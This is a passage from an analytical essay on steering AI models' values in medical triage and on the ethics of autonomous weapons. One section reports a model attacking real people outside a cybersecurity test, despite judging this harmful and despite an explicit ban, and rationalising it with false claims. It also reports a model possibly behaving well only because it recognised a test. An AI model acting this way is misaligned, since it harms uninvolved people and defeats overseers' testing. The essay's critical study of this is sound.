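
The dataset also does not record what medics chose. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios, drawing on earlier research and on interviews with triage experts. Each scenario's writer assigned its labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. The dataset therefore tests whether a model can act out a tendency described to it. The programme measured the tendencies of actual medics later.

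### Turning an attribute up or down

Hu and colleagues steer a model by putting an instruction before the scenario. The instruction defines the attribute and describes how someone with a high or low level of it behaves. The model then writes out its reasoning and picks an answer. This requires no retraining, so an operator can change the setting from one patient to the next.

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so Hu and colleagues added a vote. They ran each scenario five times with the "high" instruction and five times with the "low" one. When they wanted high fairness, they counted each "high" answer as a vote for the chosen patient and each "low" answer as a vote against. If the model picks patient A four times under "high" and once under "low", and patient B the other times, A scores 4 − 1 = 3, B scores 1 − 4 = −3, and A is treated. If the model picks A every time under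 both instructions, A scores zero, because answers that don't change with the instruction give no information about fairness.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software for comparing steered and unsteered models side by side, and demonstrates it with an uncomfortable case. A car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. With no attribute set, the model treats the thief first and gives the severity of the injuries as its reason. With moral desert set to high, the same model treats the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

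Many doctors would find the second answer ugly, and most people think of compassion as going to whoever is suffering most. Still, some people would make the same choice as the steered model. The programme aims to reproduce a trusted person's judgement, including the parts other people dislike.

### How well the steering works

Hu and colleagues score a model on whether it picks the answer that matches the requested setting. They combine its results for the high and low settings, so a model has to do well at both to score highly. The best of their four models, Llama 2 13B, scored 43.8 without steering, 74.7 with the instruction, and 84.3 with both the instruction and the vote.

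Ravichandran and colleagues tested four newer models on the same scenarios, using the instruction without the vote. The steered models matched the setting in 65.7 to 75.3 per cent of cases on average, against about 50 per cent for unsteered ones. A model that ignores the setting scores 50 per cent because it gives the same answer for "high" and "low", and that answer is right for only one of them. Kaleido-XXL, a specialised model that estimates how relevant a value is to an action and whether the value counts for or against the action, did best at 82.6 per cent.

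Some of these averages come from very small samples. Kaleido-XXL got a perfect score on protocol focus, but that attribute has only three scenarios, so the score is based on six answers. It scored exactly 50 per cent on fairness, the attribute most people would want in a triage system.

In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found frequent errors in the original scenarios, revised them and expanded the set to 200. In their method, the model lists the possible actions and the relevant facts, weights each fact, discards those with negligible weight and adds up the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this matched the requested setting 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for majority voting. All these models are old now, and current ones would probably follow the instructions more closely.

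### Whose judgement the machine copies

The programme later measured real medics. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. By then the researchers were using four different attributes: how much medics tend to favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, favour members of their own unit, protect themselves from danger, and look for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones.

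Each medic answered test questions, and the researchers then showed them decisions from AI systems set to decide much as the medic had, from systems set to decide very differently, and from an unsteered baseline. The medics trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.22, which would account for only around 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate decisions to either a matched system or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time. Their test answers also predicted how they behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties. This suggests that the attributes capture something about how medics act, as well as how they answer test questions.

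But people may trust a system that shares their faults. If a medic treats casualties from their own unit first, a system closely matched to that medic will do the same, and the medic will probably be happy with it. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so this priority could be unlawful in wartime. A wounded prisoner also has reason to care whose attributes the system copies, but the study did not include patients' views.

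DARPA's answer is to copy "trusted" people, meaning those whom others already rely on for these decisions. That moves the problem to whoever selects them. The programme's defenders can also say that the attributes make favouritism visible. A hospital or an army that sees a high score for favouring one's own unit can refuse to copy it, whereas the same bias in a human medic may go unnoticed for years. This is a good reply if someone has the authority to refuse and uses it.

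Copying the judgement of a group instead of an individual has not worked well so far. Ravichandran and colleagues tried to make models answer American opinion surveys as people of a given region, education or income would. With the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, average accuracy rose only from 58.6 to 58.8 per cent, and it fell from 70 to 56 per cent for people earning $100,000 or more. A label such as "high income" evidently does little to help a model predict how those people judge things.

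### Kidneys and coin flips

Researchers can instead test whether a model reproduces the choices of many people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with the human participants in three earlier studies. In each case, two patients needed a kidney and only one kidney was available.

In the first comparison, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many family members depended on them. Each model judged fourteen pairs of patients sixty times. Like most people, the models generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they weighed dependants differently from people. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred patients with more when nothing else differed, but departed from human choices when age or drinking differed as well.

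This is the part of the study that bears most directly on compassion. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking about what happens to the family after the decision. A child who may lose a parent appears in the scenario only as a number, so people need some imagination to see the child as someone who will suffer.

The second comparison used every possible pairing of eight patient profiles, with 289 human participants. People usually put age ahead of drinking, but they might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. These models behaved very much as if they followed fixed rules, which nobody had written down or approved, although learning from human writing was supposed to avoid the rigidity of hand-written rules.

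Dickerson and colleagues also used cases designed to divide people. Models and people agreed when one patient was better on every count, but most models often went against the human majority when the considerations conflicted. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and to how many hours the patient would work afterwards, while people cared more about how long each patient had waited. In many models, nothing outweighed a record of serious crime, not even a patient's children.

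People also disagree with each other far more than a model disagrees with itself. In the first comparison, 17 per cent of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for the models. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with a crowd on the grounds that a hospital would consult one system again and again. Suppose 83 doctors in 100 would favour one type of patient and 17 the other. When different doctors decide, patients of the second type get some kidneys, but they might never get one if every hospital used the same model.

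The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across nearly all the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped more often than the other models but still much less than people. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed little overall. Flipping a coin can be humane, because it is a way to admit that neither patient deserves to lose. If a model always picks one patient, the doctor can't tell from its choice that the case was close.

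Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, made models a good deal better at predicting people's choices. Dickerson and colleagues took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30 and tested them on the last 10. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58 per cent of the choices to 77 per cent. With the coin flip as a third option, its accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent.

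A score of 77 per cent is better than it sounds. A model that always gave the majority answer in the fourteen-pair comparison would have matched only 83 per cent of individual choices, though the cases there were different. But a simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, scored 78 per cent on the same test as the fine-tuned model. So most of what fine-tuning taught the model about these patients would have fitted on a card that a transplant committee could read and debate.

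After fine-tuning, the models flipped a coin much more often, but often not in the same cases as the person. More than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped. Doctors may find a machine that hesitates in the wrong cases worse than one that never hesitates.

Dickerson and colleagues note two limits on how far their results apply. The human participants came mainly from rich Western countries, and the scenarios isolate a value judgement that would be only one part of a real allocation, which also depends on tissue matching, distance and regulations.

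### Learning reasons from correction

Neither an attribute setting nor fine-tuning produces the kind of readable list that Arkin wanted. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tries to combine the two approaches by having the machine learn a set of explicit reasons from people.

In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and receives numerical rewards for good results. Dargasz's simulated robot has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the river, where they drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot can also knock people off the bridge. If it gets rewards only for deliveries, it will leave people to drown.

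A "moral judge", who could be a group of people with a stake in the system, watches and corrects it. When the robot ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot then adds a default rule, one that holds unless a stronger reason overrides it:

person in the water → rescue them

Another correction might add "person on the bridge → do not push them off", and a third might specify which rule takes priority when the robot cannot follow both. From then on, the robot checks which facts are present, finds the rules they trigger, and drops any rule that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Separate components carry out the remaining rules. One blocks forbidden movements, and another has learned how to perform a rescue.

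At Anzio, Trevelyan could have been the judge. If a machine had proposed to shoot the German, he could have told it that a man's posing no threat is a reason to hold fire, and the machine would have applied that reason to the next such man elsewhere on the front. This method partly answers Arkin's objection to learning in the field, because each new reason comes from a person and anyone can read the result. Of the methods in this area, it comes closest to producing a machine that reasons from what moves a compassionate person.

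This approach is also the least tested. Dargasz built a working prototype, but only in a small simulated world. Its moral judge was a program following rules, whereas human judges contradict each other and themselves. A robot must also be able to detect a fact before it can learn that the fact matters, so Trevelyan's correction would have been useless to a machine that could not tell whether a man was a threat.

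The ranking of reasons can also cause problems. Dargasz considers a robot that has learned to rank rescuing people above not pushing them, so it pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. Dargasz calls this arguably sound reasoning and therefore morally justifiable. Many people would strongly disagree, because they think harming someone is worse than failing to save someone else, and the push would put a second person in the water. Explicit reasons let critics find the ranking and object to it, but don't guarantee that it is right.

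### Whether a setting is a value

The thief's place in the queue depended on one instruction, and an operator could have reversed it again a second later. This is a strange way to hold a value. A nurse who values fairness would object if a manager told her to favour her friends, and might refuse. If she switched at once and defended favouritism as fluently as she had defended fairness, her colleagues would conclude that she had never cared about fairness.

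Models do show a little of this resistance. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o with majority voting matched a "high" setting 89 per cent of the time and a "low" one only 50 per cent. Low fairness means favouring friends and important people, so some of these failures may be to the model's credit. DecisionFlow raised the "low" figure to 68 per cent, which Chen and colleagues count as an improvement. It is one if the goal is to follow the user, but the score cannot distinguish a model that misunderstands an instruction from one that resists a bad one. Nor is "high" always the kinder setting, as the thief's case shows, so decency alone cannot explain why the models lean towards it.

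Defenders of the triage work can reply that the machine doesn't need values of its own, because the setting applies the doctor's values to cases the doctor has no time to consider. An unsteered model also has tendencies, which no one chose. A setting is at least visible on a screen, so a hospital can record, lock or forbid it.

This reply is convincing for a system that advises a doctor about patients in the next room, but weaker when someone fixes the setting in advance and then leaves. The person who set moral desert to "high" may have been thinking of drunk drivers and never imagined a badly injured thief. Arkin's governor has the same difficulty with the convoy and the taxi.

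### Moral answers and actual conduct

Almost all the evidence so far consists of answers to questions, and a system that answers humanely may act differently in the middle of a task. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) examined a clear case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In July 2026 the institute was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went outside the limits of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations.

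Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They added successive pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the target. After about four pieces, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When left to continue its task, it still attacked in every observed run after sixteen pieces. When they also added an explicit statement that it must not attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

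Other models had the same gap to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in three models.

So knowing the right answer did not guarantee that a model would act on it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also tended to justify carrying on by claiming, on poor grounds, that its target was not a real person, an excuse that people have long used too.

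People do not always live up to their scruples either, as Graves showed when he handed over his rifle. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which is meant to keep a model within the limits people set, may carry over less well to long and difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, developers could train models on long tasks as well. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in this experiment, which is encouraging. But the researchers think this may be partly because it identified the experiment as a possible test of its alignment. If so, it might behave less well outside a test.

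The best defence of the triage work is that a triage adviser has no long task during which it could stop taking the patient into account. Someone describes two casualties, the system names one, and a medic decides what to do. This defence holds only while the system remains an adviser. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the aim of In the Moment's second phase, which began in April 2025, as "human-off-the-loop delegation" of high-stakes decisions. The new field for this phase is cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), and Mythos 5 was doing that kind of work when it attacked.

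## The case that only a person may decide

A medic who disagrees with a triage adviser can ignore it. Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several philosophers want a person to have the last word over lethal force as well, and most of their reasons do not depend on how well a machine judges. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) reports that the ICRC separates ethical objections based on the limits of technology from those that would remain however capable the technology became. Rosert and Sauer explain in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that campaigners should care about the difference because, if the complaint is that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the weapon becomes acceptable once it can.

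### The freedom not to fire

In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler had the chance to shoot down a damaged American B-17 bomber, which would have qualified him for the Knight's Cross. Instead he escorted it to safety, to keep other German planes from firing on it. Christof Heyns, a lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, cites the case as an example of what autonomous weapons would end (Heyns, 2017). He points out that an attack in war now has to be legal and that a person must also think it warranted in the particular case, a second requirement that autonomous weapons remove.

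Leveringhaus's Argument from Human Agency, in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry* (2022), starts from the claim that sparing a soldier is often morally better than killing him, even when killing him is permissible. A person can act on that claim only if they can still decline to kill when the moment comes. When an autonomous weapon replaces a soldier, nobody can revise the decision to kill at that moment, because the weapon attacks once it has picked a target from the category in its programming. Leveringhaus accepts that enemy soldiers have no right to be spared, but he thinks rights are only part of morality and that pity and mercy can also be good reasons to spare them.

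The ICRC also wants to preserve human agency, but it is more concerned with control than mercy. It holds that human involvement in developing, deploying and activating a weapon is not enough. The intention of the person who activates the weapon must also be closely connected to the specific attack that follows. That connection would probably hold if a weapon were sent to destroy a known radar station in the next ten minutes, but probably not if it were sent to hunt soldiers across a valley for a week, since nobody would know whom it would kill, or where. The ICRC therefore favours limits on targets, area and duration, and suggests that ethics may rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people altogether.

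Even if programmers wrote some rules for mercy into the weapon, nobody would be there to notice a reason for mercy that they had missed.

A more troubling reply is that a person who can choose to hold fire can also choose to open fire. Leveringhaus mentions Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant in Afghanistan who left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. Leveringhaus uses the case to show that states can compensate victims even when a soldier acted alone, but it also shows the harm human agency can do. A machine that only followed its programming would have neither escorted the bomber nor gone on the rampage.

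Leveringhaus concedes that lives saved could outweigh the loss of agency. Suppose that over some months soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake or in anger and spare two enemy soldiers out of mercy, while machines would kill four civilians and spare nobody. The machines would leave four more people alive. Since the two enemy soldiers had no right to be spared, his argument doesn't forbid the exchange. He insists only that the gain be large and that the weapons' advocates prove it, which he doubts they can do with current technology. This demand for evidence claims less than a prohibition would, which is partly why his argument is probably the most defensible one for keeping a person in charge.

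### No one to appeal to

Heyns goes further and argues that when a machine kills people, it violates their dignity even if they are lawful targets. In his view, every person has a worth of their own, and anyone who kills must treat the victim as a separate and irreplaceable individual. A machine cannot do this because it does not understand what a life is worth. It reduces its victims to objects and leaves them "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

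His best analogy is with the mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies have condemned laws that require judges to sentence everyone who meets certain criteria to death, because a legislature cannot know in advance that no other punishment would be adequate in a particular case. The analogy holds even though the law of war lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers by category, without considering them as individuals, because it does not require them to. A weapon that fires on everyone in the category turns that permission into something like a mandatory sentence.

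Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which overturned a law that let the defence minister authorise shooting down a hijacked airliner. Doing so might save people in the building the plane was heading for, but the court held that it would violate the dignity of those on board. The passengers would be innocent, unlike soldiers in battle, so the ruling does not settle the question of autonomous weapons. It does show why the argument from dignity appeals to campaigners. Someone who accepts it can reject a machine no matter how many lives it saves, whereas Leveringhaus's argument no longer holds if the machine saves enough.

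Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would offend dignity because they cannot value life, have no compassion to hold them back, and turn people into data points. In its view, the offence lies in the process that leads to a death, whatever the outcome.

But much ordinary killing in war also fits this description. During the Kosovo war, Leveringhaus recalls, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet, received coordinates, released their bombs and went home. They saw no one on the ground, and no one there could appeal to them. A soldier firing a mortar towards enemy positions does not know whom he will hit either. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would be a case for pacifism, or none of them does.

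Heyns anticipates this objection. He admits that many people under attack have no real chance of appealing to anyone, but says that until now nobody has had to rule out all hope of it. He thinks the world would be bleaker for everyone without that hope. This may be true, but it is a claim about harm to everyone who knows that such weapons exist, rather than to the person who dies, and it rests on a guess about how people would feel.

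The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, as Sharkey (2018) reports, objects that writers use "dignity" to mean all of morality, or simply to express revulsion. He would apply the word only to individuals and limit it to a short list of basic rights, such as freedom from severe humiliation and the right not to be used merely as a means. On this account, civilians have a stronger claim than soldiers that autonomous weapons violate their dignity, because civilians cannot leave the war and may live in dread of weapons that are unpredictable and belong to only one side. That dread could be severe enough to violate their dignity, as torture does, but missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause it too. Birnbacher thinks soldiers have a weaker claim because they know what war involves and may have been able to opt out, though it is hard to say that conscripts could.

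Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban, agrees that autonomous weapons are against human dignity but denies that they are unique in this. She thinks the appeal to dignity is useful for campaigning but too unclear to justify a ban on its own. She is more convinced by the argument that the weapons cannot tell civilians from fighters or understand what people are doing. Because this argument depends on what machines can do, it would no longer hold if they acquired moral understanding, though Sharkey sees no good reason to expect that they will.

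Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, considers two meanings of dignity in a personal contribution to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). If dignity is a value that comes from our ability to choose, every weapon attacks it, since the dead can't make choices. If it is a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but so would being killed by a virus. The comparison with a virus seems hasty, because the insult may lie in an army's decision to send a machine, and nobody decides to send an ordinary virus.

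*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons need a property that all these weapons have, that no other weapon has and that is always inconsistent with dignity. They have struggled to agree on one. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, frames the problem as violence by something non-conscious against a conscious being. A landmine fits that description too, but Heyns would not mind, since he believes that similar reasoning helped to get landmines banned. The property also need not be unique for the argument to work. If bombing from 15,000 feet also offends dignity, that may be a reason to object to the bombing, though few governments that support a ban on autonomous weapons would go that far.

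Machines might also reduce indignity. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics*, a reply to the dignity objection, notes that imprecise weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly and without care. A weapon that killed at once might spare people such a death, though it might not spare them the indignity Heyns has in mind.

### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) looks to the relationship between the killer and the person killed to explain what is wrong with autonomous weapons. His main premise comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that anything we intentionally do to people must be aimed at them as subjects, in a way that they could recognise as a response to them. This applies even in war. A soldier who asks whether someone is a civilian already treats that person as someone who may have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow suggests that this relationship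 is missing when an autonomous weapon launches an attack because, in an important sense, nobody decides that the target should die.

Sparrow himself raises the best objection, which is that his argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is not a moral agent, it may be only a tool, and the killer would then be the officer who sent it. The officer does not know who will die, but neither does one who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If respect is possible in that case, it is hard to see why it should be impossible with a robot. Sparrow's partial answer is that the more advocates praise these weapons' ability to make complex decisions alone, the less plausible it is to call the weapons tools. But he concedes that some of the weapons in development probably have no agency at all.

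Sparrow therefore relies instead on convention. Armies must not mutilate the enemy's dead, although a corpse cannot suffer, because mutilation expresses contempt. Societies differ on what counts as contempt, but the duty not to show it is more than a convention. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and interprets this hostility as a belief that sending a robot treats human beings "like vermin". He argues that if sending a robot expresses this, it is disrespectful, and the officer's relationship to the victim is one of contempt.

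This retreat leaves the argument with a weakness. Public feeling could change as people got used to the weapons, and the same act would then stop expressing contempt. Sparrow answers that people once considered chemical weapons legitimate too, and that if a campaign against the weapons succeeds, people may come to see its success as the discovery of something that was true all along. That could happen, but people may also stop being shocked by the weapons.

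In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, retired US Army colonel C. Anthony Pfaff accepts much of Sparrow's account but thinks that using safer weapons can show respect in another way. He borrows a principle from the political theorist Arthur Applbaum that a policy acts for a person's sake if it sometimes benefits them and never harms them. By this principle, using autonomous weapons respects the people they protect if the weapons make attacks more accurate and prevent killings out of rage or fatigue, without putting anyone at greater risk.

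This is a good reply for civilians, if the weapons really are safer for them. It does not work for enemy soldiers, who are Sparrow's main concern. A machine that never tires, rarely misses and never takes pity puts them at more risk, and men like the German at Anzio could die as a result. Pfaff could say that soldiers have no right to the chance of a merciful enemy, but he would then only be repeating that the killing is permissible, which Sparrow did not deny.

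### Refusing a criminal order

Another reason to keep people in the chain of command is that they can refuse to commit a crime. Large massacres usually need many participants, and a government that orders one has to worry about whether they will obey. In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns warned that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress their own citizens, and repeated an observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. Human Rights Watch adds that the threat of these weapons alone could keep people from protesting.

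Soldiers are an unreliable safeguard against unlawful orders. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, several American soldiers refused orders to shoot unarmed villagers, but others obeyed and killed hundreds of people. An engineer could therefore propose a weapon with coded refusals that no commander can override. Arkin's ethical governor can refuse to fire, but a commander can switch its rules off. A stricter design would lock the most basic prohibitions, such as the one on attacking civilians. Such a weapon would not be subject to the fear of court martial or the peer pressure that can lead soldiers to obey.

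Who holds the key to the lock matters a great deal. If the government holds it, the refusal protects people against a rogue officer but not against the government itself, which is the case that worries Heyns. If the manufacturer holds it, a private company gains a veto over a national army, and the government can pressure the company or buy elsewhere. A foreign supplier might keep the key from an abusive client, but could also use it to disable the client's weapons during a war. International inspectors would be a better choice in principle, but they would need access to some of a country's most secret software and some assurance that nobody replaced it after they left.

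Even a perfect lock on the rule would not protect the data the weapon uses to apply it. A regime could enter protesters into the system as armed insurgents, and the weapon would then attack them while obeying its prohibition on attacking civilians. A soldier sent to the same square might see that they were students with placards. Developers also cannot yet rely on a model's learned refusals in place of hard-coded ones, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit ban.

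The deeper difference between soldiers and machines is how many people a tyrant has to win over. Thousands of soldiers can each refuse an order, so a tyrant who persuades or frightens one of them still has to win over the rest. Machines all refuse according to the same code, so whoever gains control of it can remove the refusal from every machine with one update. Locked prohibitions are still worth having because they would stop some crimes that soldiers would commit, but they are a poor replacement for soldiers who can say no.

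### What the law requires

The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36 warns about weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". The Committee may have meant all autonomous weapons, or only those that lack these qualities.

The comment interprets the right to life, which prohibits "arbitrary" killing. The Committee counts a killing as arbitrary if it is unlawful, inappropriate, unjust or unpredictable, or if it lacks due process. This definition is compatible with Heyns's view that a death can be arbitrary because nobody considered the particular case. In war, however, lawyers mostly take the meaning of "arbitrary" from the law of war, which permits attacks on enemy soldiers. The comment therefore offers less protection to soldiers facing military robots than to suspects facing police robots.

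Human Rights Watch concedes that the right to life "does not require the exercise of compassion in particular". Compassion can make compliance easier by helping an officer use no more force than necessary. The same publication also claims that compassion is necessary to uphold the right. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the concession is more convincing. If compassion matters because it helps limit force, a machine that limited force to the same degree without compassion would also comply.

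The other legal source is the Martens Clause, which appears in the preambles to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and in Additional Protocol I. Where no treaty covers a matter, the clause protects civilians and combatants through established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In a statement to a UN meeting, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the clause obliges states to consider ethics. It linked the principles of humanity to compassion, which it said moves people to treat each other humanely and which machines lack. Its 2018 report concluded that fully autonomous weapons would breach both standards and that states should ban them in advance.

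The principles of humanity are less closely tied to compassion than they sound, because they concern how people are treated, and someone can treat a prisoner humanely out of habit or fear of punishment. Whether acting for the right reasons matters in itself is a moral question outside the clause. Sparrow's argument fits better under public conscience, since it already depends on what people find contemptuous. But a survey showing that people dislike a weapon does not show that the law forbids it, and lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can prohibit a weapon. According to Sharkey, the philosopher Patrick Lin thought the clause's meaning needed more work before anyone relied on it in this debate. The clause matters most while states have no specific treaty on these weapons, and they still have none.

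Peter Asaro, another philosopher, goes further and argues that the law of war contains an unwritten rule that a human must make the decision to kill. On this view, a commander cannot hand the decision to a machine, because the law never gave anyone the power to kill without thinking about it. But artillery crews have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. Someone did the thinking when choosing the area to shell, and a defender of autonomous weapons can say the same about choosing where to release them.

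### A weapon that makes no mistakes

If a weapon attacked only lawful targets and never caused excessive harm to civilians, Sharkey's preferred objection would no longer apply, and the weapon might well satisfy General Comment No. 36. The argument from dignity would be unaffected. Human Rights Watch says explicitly that its concern would remain even if the weapons made no errors, though it thinks error-free weapons are extremely unlikely. Anyone who rejected that argument because of the bomber pilots would still reject it.

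Even a faultless weapon would remove the freedom not to fire. It would have shot down the bomber that Stigler spared, because the bomber was a lawful target. The argument therefore still holds in principle, but a faultless weapon is also the one most likely to save enough civilians to outweigh it in practice. Sparrow's argument does not depend on accuracy either, although it relies on public hostility, which might soften after years without a wrongful death.

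Whether a weapon that makes no mistakes would carry out criminal orders depends on what counts as a mistake. If "no mistakes" means that the weapon reliably does what its commander wants, it is more dangerous in the hands of a criminal government than a weapon that often breaks down. If it means that the weapon never commits a crime, whoever gives the orders, then by definition it will not carry out criminal orders. The worry then is whether that will still be true after the next change to its code.

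### Triage and the withdrawal of treatment

In a passage that Sharkey quotes, Heyns proposes human control as a guiding principle for artificial intelligence in general, not just for weapons, because replacing human decisions would undermine what makes life valuable. Hospitals are a good test of how far the arguments reach, since decisions there are also about life and death but are not intended to kill.

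The freedom to hold back also applies to withdrawing treatment. Software could be set to switch off a ventilator when a patient's estimated chance of survival falls below 5 per cent. A doctor who saw the same estimate could wait another day because the patient's daughter is on a plane. Software that acted alone would remove that choice, just as an autonomous weapon removes the soldier's. Triage is different, because a medic who can treat only one of two casualties at a time cannot show mercy by doing nothing when holding back means abandoning someone.

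The chance to appeal is more useful in a hospital than on a battlefield, because patients and relatives can talk to a doctor, explain what the patient would have wanted and ask for another opinion. Pfaff compares autonomous weapons with a machine judge, which could weigh more data than a human judge but could not ask itself whether it would have acted as the defendant did. He also cites the European Union's right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A similar right makes sense for a family facing the withdrawal of treatment, but it is less practical after an explosion with forty casualties. It can also be unfair when organs or beds are scarce, because an articulate family may secure one for their relative ahead of a patient with no visitors.

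Sparrow's argument is weakest here. Nagel's principle concerns what we do to people intentionally, and a doctor who gives the only liver to one patient does not intend the others to die. Many people also accept a lottery between equally deserving patients, as participants did when Dickerson and colleagues let them flip a coin for a kidney. A coin can't understand the value of life, but nobody thinks the coin flip insults the loser. The lottery is acceptable because people first looked at both patients and decided that neither had the better claim. That suggests a person should decide when to use an impersonal method, but it does not rule such methods out.

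The argument that a person can refuse an order applies almost unchanged to hospitals. A government or hospital manager might tell staff to put members of some ethnic group at the back of the queue, and a nurse can refuse, leak the instruction or quietly ignore it. A system that matches whatever attributes its operator selects would carry out the order within seconds. Programming a system to reject such orders is more promising in hospitals than in weapons, because regulators can inspect medical software without asking for military secrets, and a ban on sorting patients by ethnicity is fairly easy to test. Someone would still have to keep the manager from changing the code after the inspection.

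## The case for reliable conduct without compassion

Heller would choose a weapon over human soldiers if it obeyed the law of war more reliably than they do, even though it would feel nothing. His 2023 article gives three replies to critics who say that soldiers must be human because only people can feel compassion.

Peter Asaro and a few others hold that the law of war explicitly requires compassion. Heller answers that this claim can only be about enemy soldiers, since deliberately killing civilians is always unlawful, whatever anyone feels about them. As the Anzio case showed, the law doesn't require anyone to spare an enemy soldier who is a lawful target, so a weapon could comply without compassion. This defeats the legal claim, but most of Heller's opponents make an ethical one.

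Heller then argues that an army cannot have its soldiers' compassion without their anger, fear and stress, which he thinks cause far more deaths than compassion prevents. He says compassion makes no difference to people who kill from a great distance, makes little to a drone operator who sees people as smudges on a screen, and cannot prevent accidents. It has already failed when soldiers kill civilians on purpose, and Heller cites the Early Warning Project, which listed 20 places where deliberate violence was killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody keeps a matching count of the people whom soldiers spared. Killing on such a scale also usually follows a policy rather than a burst of anger, and a government could give the same policy to machines.

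Heller's last reply is that compassion can do harm. Sergeant Chesteron feared that the German at Anzio would reveal where the British trenches were, and Heller adds that the man might later have executed prisoners or murdered Jews. Nobody in the trench could know whether he would do any of this. Heller also argues that an army whose soldiers often spared enemies out of mercy would lose the war, which would be welcome if it were the aggressor but terrible if it were defending its country.

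### Safe and lawful

Heller takes his standard from George Lucas, who asks that unmanned systems be safe and reliable, do what their programmers intend without error or accident, and have programming that conforms to international law. Lucas's *Automated warfare* describes an unmanned underwater vehicle tracking a foreign submarine that has been surveying the seabed near disputed islands. The submarine flees into a marine sanctuary administered by a third country. Standing orders would require a human commander to ask headquarters for clearance or give up the chase. Programmers can fairly easily make the vehicle do the same, so it would show restraint without caring about the sanctuary or the third country.

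Lucas calls such missions "highly scripted", and the example is easy because a chart shows where the sanctuary begins and no lives are at stake. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* makes the same point with weapons. A Brimstone missile searching for tanks within a set area only has to tell a tank from a passenger vehicle, while a robot sentry at a checkpoint must make much finer distinctions. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, likewise asks when, where and how to use autonomous weapons, and considers missions such as protection and denying terrain to an enemy.

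No weapon works without error, so supporters usually accept a lower standard than Lucas does. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* follows Arkin in requiring only that a machine behave better than the average soldier. The better soldiers behave, the harder that standard is to meet.

### What the 2006 survey measured

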